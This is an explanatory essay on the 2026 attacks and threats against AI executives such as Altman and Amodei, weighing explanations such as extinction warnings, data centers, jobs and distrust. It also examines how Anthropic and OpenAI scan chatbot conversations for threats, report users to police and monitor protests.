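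Attention quickly turned to organised campaigners. Nolan's newsletter links to another Fortune article about two groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, that were "facing questions" after the attack. But the federal complaint does not connect Moreno-Gama with any organisation. According to the Justice Department, he asked others to join "his movement", which suggests that he saw himself as starting his own.

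Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on the technology, so a violent act by one believer doesn't reduce the danger. People who sincerely think the risk is real have good reason to say so. Rather than blaming the warnings themselves, it is more reasonable to criticize how they are expressed, such as whether they portray individual executives as murderers or make violence seem like the only remaining option.

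Other critics accept that the warnings frightened people but hold the AI companies responsible. Nolan writes that technology executives have said for years that AI could help people build bioweapons, cause mass unemployment and perhaps end humanity. She suggests that fear has also been good marketing. The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted in The Week, finds it odd that executives who issued such warnings seem shocked that people listened. Il Post makes a similar point and adds that the chief executives only recently began to reassure the public.

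Some people inside the industry partly agree. Roon, a pseudonymous account that many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, complained that AI labs were damaging public trust in AI to win small advantages over each other. The complaint concerns competition between companies more than warnings of extinction. A company that attacks a competitor's safety record may gain a customer but make people more suspicious of the whole industry.

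A third group of explanations starts with what AI is already doing, or what people think it is doing, to their lives:

- **Jobs.** Many people fear for their work, and young people already face a difficult job market. Economists disagree about how much of that AI has caused.
- **Data centers.** Residents object to the water and electricity these buildings use, to higher utility bills, and to the dust and noise of construction.
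- **Personal harm.** Families have sued AI companies over deaths, including those of teenagers, that they blame on psychological harm from the technology.
- **War.** The military use of AI has also made people uneasy.

On this view, people would resent AI companies even if nobody had ever warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Opposition to data centers is the easiest of these grievances to measure. According to Nolan, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth a combined $98 billion between April and June 2025. The Week gives a smaller total, $64 billion, for a longer period of two years, so the two figures cannot cover the same set of projects. They probably come from different counts or dates, but both show strong opposition well before the 2026 attacks.

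### Amodei's explanation

In a 2026 Twitter post, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative opinion of AI and called this a big problem, but he denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust", he wrote, arguing that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry and always suspect a new scheme to take advantage of them.

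He was explaining public opinion, not the attacks or threats, so it would be wrong to quote him as saying that distrust made someone throw a firebomb.

Amodei also has a personal stake in the answer. He is one of the industry's best-known voices on the dangers of AI, so an explanation that plays down the effect of such warnings clears him of much of the blame. He may still be right, since distrust of large companies is older than modern AI and would help explain why reassurances from AI companies often fail. Nolan notes, for example, that many people still believe AI data centers use enormous amounts of water, although most may use less than some early estimates suggested.

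The weakness in his argument is that distrust and warnings are hard to separate. One reason The Week gives for the backlash is that AI's creators predict it will eliminate half of white-collar jobs in five years. Someone angry about those predictions may be reacting to the warning, to the threat of losing a job, and to a company that builds the product despite its prediction. The last reaction is a form of distrust, but the company's warning helped create it.

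### What the suspects' motives show

The best way to test these explanations of the violence is to compare them with what the people involved reportedly said or wrote.

| Incident | Grievance on record | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis councilman's home | Note opposing data centers | Data centers |
| Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of human extinction; defence cites psychosis | Warnings about AI, or mental illness |
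| Gunfire near Altman's home | None reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic's lobby | None reported | Unknown |
| Job applicant | Anthropic stole his work | Personal grievance |
| Refund demand | Money | Personal grievance |

The extinction explanation fits the most serious case well and none of the others, but even in that case it is incomplete. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document attributed to him, he feared extinction, but the public evidence doesn't show where he got the idea. He could have learned it from activists, the companies' own executives, or news coverage of either, so blaming any one of these sources for the attack is speculation.

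His mental health also makes the cause harder to determine. A person in psychosis may build a delusion out of whatever fear is prominent at the time. If that happened here, warnings about AI may have influenced his choice of target without causing his violence. The trial, if there is one, may produce better evidence on this than any of the commentary written in April.

The Indianapolis shooting is the strongest evidence for the data center explanation. Someone fired 13 bullets into the home of a councilman who had supported a new data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note is consistent with the councilman's public position and a dispute that was already under way, though a note can mislead. The shooting also shows that a person can attack someone over AI without any known concern about human extinction.

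The grievances at Anthropic are more ordinary. A bank or a retailer could receive much the same threats from an applicant who thinks it stole his work or a customer who wants his money back. The applicant's accusation has something in common with Amodei's account, because the applicant believed the company had cheated him. But the accusation was about his own work, and no evidence shows that he distrusted the industry as a whole. AI companies will probably receive more threats of this kind as they gain customers and job applicants, even if public opinion of AI improves.

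Job losses do not appear as a motive in any of the incidents, although they are perhaps the most common explanation of public hostility to AI. This may be chance, since there were few cases and two have no known motive. Still, the most widespread complaint about AI may not be the one most likely to lead to violence.

Fame may explain the choice of target better than any of these grievances explains the decision to attack. Nolan suggests that Altman has been targeted because he is the industry's most visible figure, since people who can name only one AI company usually name OpenAI. The same reasoning would apply to Amodei as he becomes better known. An attacker's motive doesn't matter to a guard if people who fear extinction and people who fear unemployment would both look for someone famous to blame.

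### What the polls show

Polls from early 2026 showed that AI was already unpopular in the United States before the April attacks. An NBC News survey in March found that 26% of voters had a positive view of it and 46% a negative one. Of the subjects NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular.

In a poll published in early April, Gallup found that members of Generation Z, roughly in their teens and twenties, had become much less excited and noticeably angrier about AI within a year.

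| Generation Z's feelings about AI | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |

Gallup attributed the change to fears that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, which supports the view that everyday concerns drive much of the public's hostility. The timing also counts against warnings of extinction as the main cause, because executives had been issuing them for years before this sudden change. The warnings could still have contributed, particularly if young people began to take them more seriously as the technology improved.

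The polls are less useful for judging Amodei's explanation. Nolan reports no question from either survey about trust in AI companies, and a person can dislike AI but trust the people who make it. Data center disputes fit Amodei's explanation reasonably well, since residents often reject a developer's promises about water and bills. They also fit the simpler explanation that people don't want a large industrial building nearby.

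Moreno-Gama and the two people arrested after the gunfire are all the right age to belong to the generation Gallup surveyed. But three suspects are far too few to establish a pattern, and young adults are arrested more often than older people for every kind of violent crime. The anger Gallup measured was also mainly about jobs, while the document attributed to Moreno-Gama was about extinction.

### Disliking AI and supporting violence

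Going by Nolan's report, neither poll measured support for violence. A voter with a negative view of AI might want stronger regulation, a new job or a more accurate chatbot. Although 31% of young people said AI made them angry, most angry people never consider hurting anyone.

More than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, so 46% of voters would be roughly 70 million people. The incidents recorded in 2026 involve fewer than ten known suspects, some of whom may have had no complaint about AI. Even 100 times as many suspects would be a tiny fraction of the people who dislike the technology.

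Most opposition has been lawful. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data center. Politicians in New York State proposed a three-year halt to permits for new data centers, and communities elsewhere have delayed projects through local planning procedures. These successes may reduce the risk of violence by giving angry people another way to get what they want, although there is no evidence from 2026 to test that idea.

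Public support for the attack on Altman was hard to measure. Many social media users justified it, according to a CNN report quoted in The Week, and some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero and compared him to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with Thompson's murder. People who post such comments are not a representative sample of the public, and their wording is sometimes ambiguous. One Reddit user wrote that violence "will be much more common" if AI continues to turn human qualities into products, which could express either approval or dread.

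A poll could ask directly whether attacks on AI executives are ever justified, but it might overstate support for them. When few people hold an opinion, respondents who misread the question or click at random can account for much of its apparent support. If 1% of respondents approve of violence and another 2% choose that answer by mistake, the poll would report 3%, three times the real level.

Even a reliable figure for public approval of such attacks would be little help in estimating the danger to Amodei. If 1% of American adults approved, that would be more than 2.5 million people, nearly all of whom would never attempt an attack.

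## How Anthropic detects threats, and the objections to its monitoring

Anthropic looks for threats in what people type to Claude and in what they say and do in public. Its Safeguards Team monitors conversations and enforces the rules for using Claude. Its security staff follow protests, public information about possible threats, and people whose behaviour has worried the company before. No public evidence shows that the security staff search Claude conversations for activists, though critics often treat the two teams' work as one surveillance system.

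### The August chat

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published the story on 4 September. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the timeline.

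Police took a report but had not arrested or charged the man by 4 September. Later accounts mention no visit to his home and no search for the rifle, so it is unclear whether anyone checked if he owned one. He told the Standard that he had been joking and, according to Lin, that he was embarrassed.

Anthropic, citing its internal policy, would not show officers the messages, so they had to rely on its description of the chat. The company told them that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, which wrongly dates the call to 2025. The words the press has quoted from the chat name only Amodei. Without the messages, police could not tell whether the man had threatened the whole staff or whether an employee had inferred this.

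"This is our safeguards process working as intended," an Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard. The process led to a ban and a police report, but the call to police came about 90 hours after the chat. Either no one read the chat for a long time, or someone read it promptly and the company took days to decide to call. Anthropic could have warned Amodei's guards in the meantime, which would make the delay less dangerous for him. The company would not have that option if a user threatened a stranger.

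### From a conversation to a police report

The clearest public description of the process comes from a Florida case six weeks later. A woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, summarises the arrest report. Together with Anthropic's published rules, it gives these steps:

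1. Software scans conversations for key phrases and potentially threatening content.
2. If a message looks severe enough, a team of people reads it.
3. Anthropic can warn the user, or limit, suspend or close the account.
4. If the reviewers judge the threat serious enough, the company tells the police.

Anthropic may act on an account before or after reporting to the police. Claude takes no part in the police report, because people at Anthropic decide whether to make one.

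Florida investigators wrote the description of the first two steps, and Anthropic has not commented publicly on the case. "Key phrases" may be a simplification, since modern software can also judge a word's context. The August chat probably went through the same steps, but no public account describes how Anthropic learned of it.

Most enforcement never reaches the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, too many for a small team to review, so software presumably decides most of them. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and the company doesn't say how many involved threats.

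Banned users can appeal. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received about 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. The 3% success rate could mean that the bans were mostly right or that the appeals process was strict. It doesn't show how accurate Anthropic's reports to police are. Anthropic has announced no appeal process for those reports, and a visit from armed officers can't be undone.

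### When Anthropic may read and share a conversation

Anthropic's usage policy tells users that the Safeguards Team "will implement detection and monitoring", as quoted in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Users can normally opt out of having their conversations train Anthropic's models, but according to ConductAtlas' summary of the July 2026 privacy policy, the opt-out doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review.

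That July policy was in force during the August chat. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, it let Anthropic share conversations with law enforcement on its own initiative, without a court order, if it had a "good faith belief" that this was justified. The policy covered individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Enterprise, Team or API accounts, which businesses and developers use.

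The current privacy policy took effect on 10 September. Constantin quotes it as allowing Anthropic to share personal data when the company believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent, and a threat to smash a data center's equipment could qualify.

The July policy therefore probably allowed Anthropic to give San Francisco police the August messages, and the internal policy it cited must have been stricter. Anthropic shared more in another case, giving the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters in a chat, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). Police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Anthropic may have changed its practice since August or considered the second threat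 more serious, but it has not publicly explained the difference.

Anthropic promises in its usage policy that it "will report to relevant authorities" any child sexual abuse material it detects, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. For threats of violence, Anthropic says only what it may do. Brinsa objects that the policies don't specify who decides whether to report a conversation, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers decide not to report.

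If Anthropic published its threshold, someone planning an attack could learn to write just below it. That is a good reason to keep the software's exact triggers secret, but not a good reason to withhold how many people the company reports or how soon a person reads a flagged chat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) doesn't provide that information. Its case studies cover seven areas, such as fraud and cyber operations, but not individual threats of violence.

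### How OpenAI's stated practice compares

OpenAI has described a similar process for ChatGPT. When a user appears to be planning to harm others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may refer the case to the police, according to a statement quoted by Futurism.

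| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Automated monitoring | Automated detection |
| People review severe cases | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that can justify telling police | Serious harm to a person or property | Serious physical harm to others |
| Must the harm be imminent? | No | Yes |
| Is a report mandatory? | No | No |

Anthropic's written policy gives it more freedom to report a user than OpenAI's statement does. But Anthropic's wording comes from a privacy policy, where lawyers usually reserve broad powers, and OpenAI was describing what its reviewers do. Anthropic's reviewers may use a narrower test in practice.

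A high threshold for reporting users to the police can leave a dangerous person unreported. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about one ChatGPT user, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their standard of "credible and imminent" risk. They banned the account instead. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, as Mother Jones (2026) recounts.

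The case is a strong argument for reporting more users, but it doesn't prove that a report would have prevented the killings, since local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the attacker. It is also a single case that became known because it ended in disaster. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar users harmed nobody after the company chose not to report them, and that number matters just as much when choosing a reporting threshold.

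### Why most flagged users are harmless

Even an accurate detector flags more harmless people than dangerous ones, because so few people who write violent things intend to act on them. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of those involve someone who is really planning violence. Monitoring software flags 99% of these, but it also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, such as jokes, crime fiction and angry venting. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation and dismiss 99% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones.

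| Stage | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Software flags | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers report to police | 89 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Stricter reviewers report to police | 59 | about 100 | 37% |

The share in the second row is the number of correct flags divided by all flags: 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000), or about one in 1,000. It is this low even though the software leaves 99.9% of harmless conversations unflagged. Human review greatly improves the odds, but 11 of every 12 people reported to the police are still harmless.

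The more cautious reviewers in the last row dismiss 99.9% of the harmless conversations but also 40% of the dangerous ones. They report about 900 fewer harmless people to the police but miss 30 more people who are planning violence. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, so a company has to decide how many mistaken reports it will accept for each attack it might prevent.

Reviewers help most when the rest of the conversation explains the alarming words, such as when a user is writing a thriller, quoting song lyrics or asking about a news story. They can also see whether a threat includes a named target, a weapon or a date.

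Context may not help reviewers tell a joke from a plan when both use the same words. In the August chat, the man named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so a careful reviewer could reasonably have been alarmed whether or not he was joking. Only someone outside the chat could check whether he owned a rifle or had travelled towards San Francisco. Reviewers also can't catch threats that the software failed to flag or that an attacker never typed.

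Anthropic's reviewers could also handle hundreds of cases without finding out how often they were right, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. If police speak to a user and no attack follows, the user may have been harmless or the visit may have deterred him.

Given what is at stake, a probability of 8% would still justify a phone call or a visit, but it would be nowhere near enough to justify punishment. Whether a mistaken report is tolerable therefore depends heavily on what the police do with it.

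### Jokes, diaries and private chats

The police apparently responded mildly in August. In Florida, deputies arrested the woman at her home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026) infers in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she didn't know Anthropic's employees could read her chats.

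The diary explanation may be untrue, but a chat does differ from a public post in who the writer expects to read it. Someone who posts a threat online usually wants others to see it, and the threat can frighten its target even if no attack follows. A chatbot user who types the same words may expect that no person will read them, and it is the company's report that then brings them to the target's attention.

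When Anthropic reports a user to the police but withholds his messages, as it did in August, it keeps a private conversation out of police files but leaves officers unable to check the accusation against what he wrote. If the messages were clearly a joke, they would be his best defence. A sensible compromise would be to share the threatening passage and enough of the surrounding conversation to show its tone, and to withhold the rest.

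Anthropic has reasons to report doubtful cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies "face significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects the pressure to report to grow as the companies become more hated, even though they know that some of the people they report shouldn't be police targets. Anthropic also has more to lose from a missed attack than from a mistaken report, which mostly harms the user.

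The August case adds a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's employees were judging a threat against their own company. They may have taken it more seriously than they would a threat against a stranger. The Florida report is some evidence against favouritism, since the sheriff's office had no known connection with Anthropic, but two cases are too few to be sure.

Malicious users could also exploit the system for swatting, in which someone makes a false threat in another person's name to send armed police to the victim. Futurism raised this danger about OpenAI, but anyone who got into another person's Claude account could try the same. Human reviewers would struggle to detect it, because the messages would look like a real threat from the account's owner.

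Anthropic's decision to report the man was defensible, even though he says he was joking. A person with a real plan would have reason to say the same thing afterwards, and the company had to decide on the evidence it had, four months after the attack on Altman's home. The delay and the refusal to share the messages are harder to defend.

### Watching protests

The dispute over activists began on 9 September 2026, when Boguslaw (2026) introduced his investigation for The American Prospect in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. A day later, the technology news site Cybernews published Krištopaitytė (2026), *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. The site wrote in the article's subheading that Anthropic lists activism as a "global threat".

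Much of the underlying evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but the two outlets' descriptions go further than the evidence does.

| On record | Where it comes from | The outlets' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence specialist will track "global threats", including terrorism, crime and activism | Anthropic's job advertisement | Anthropic regards its critics as a threat |
| A contractor warned staff that a protest had moved to an earlier time | Anthropic security staff, in a 2025 podcast | Anthropic monitors activists |
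| Staff track "concerning behavior over time" | Anthropic's statement to The Wall Street Journal | Anthropic polices "pre-crime" |
| A manager wants "predictive and preventative" threat management | The same podcast | Anthropic is building a predictive surveillance system |

The contractor is Samdesk, which sells alerts about breaking events. According to Boguslaw, its alert gave Anthropic's staff about an hour's notice, enough to steer an executive away from the protest. Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic for developing an "in-house" surveillance system to avoid the public. In this case, the tool was Samdesk's, and the staff described an alert about an event rather than a file on the people attending it.

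The job advertisement is more troubling. The duties it lists include "deep-dive research" on specific "actors" and collecting open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can find, such as news reports and public posts. That wording could cover studying a group that had threatened to break into offices or profiling someone who organises lawful marches. No published evidence shows that Anthropic has compiled profiles of lawful organisers, but the advertisement does not rule them out.

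The outlets, not Anthropic, use the term "pre-crime", which comes from a Philip K. Dick science fiction story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Anthropic can't arrest anyone, and security teams ordinarily try to stop attacks before they happen. But Boguslaw has a fair point about the lack of due process. People whom Anthropic tracks may never learn that they are being tracked, and no known procedure lets them challenge it.

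Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment, but in July it defended its tracking of individuals to the Journal, saying that a "person-of-interest process" helps it catch "escalation patterns early". The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police. This is evidence that the process picks out some people who go on to cause trouble. Its value depends on how many others Anthropic tracks, which the company hasn't published. Several correct predictions would be impressive if it tracks 20 people, but much less so if it tracks 5,000.

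Critics worry that monitoring discourages lawful protest. Someone who expects a company to record their name may stay at home, particularly if they hope to work in the technology industry. Common Dreams treats this as a First Amendment issue, but the amendment restricts the government, not private companies. It becomes more relevant when a company passes information about protesters to the police. The known police reports concern alleged threats, not protests. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's monitoring has kept people from protesting, which is hard to detect because people who stay away leave no record.

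Boguslaw also thinks the monitoring contradicts Anthropic's refusal, early in 2026, to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The comparison is weak for a protest alert, which concerns one public event. It is stronger for the scanning of Claude conversations, which covers a huge number of people who have done nothing suspicious. Even so, a company that checks its own service for threats has less power over people than a government that can combine data from many sources and imprison them.

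Boguslaw's warning about the future is more speculative. Some groups want the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He argues that this would give AI companies more access to government intelligence and let them influence which critics officials regard as extremists. There is no public record of either happening to Anthropic's critics.

In Anthropic's defence, following public information is common in corporate security, and the company has received specific threats. But the protest in the podcast took place in 2024, well before any of the publicised threats. Keeping an executive away from a disruptive crowd is a better justification for that alert, and it requires knowing only the time and place of a protest. The threats of 2026 can justify tracking the people who made them, but not people who have only organised or attended a lawful protest.
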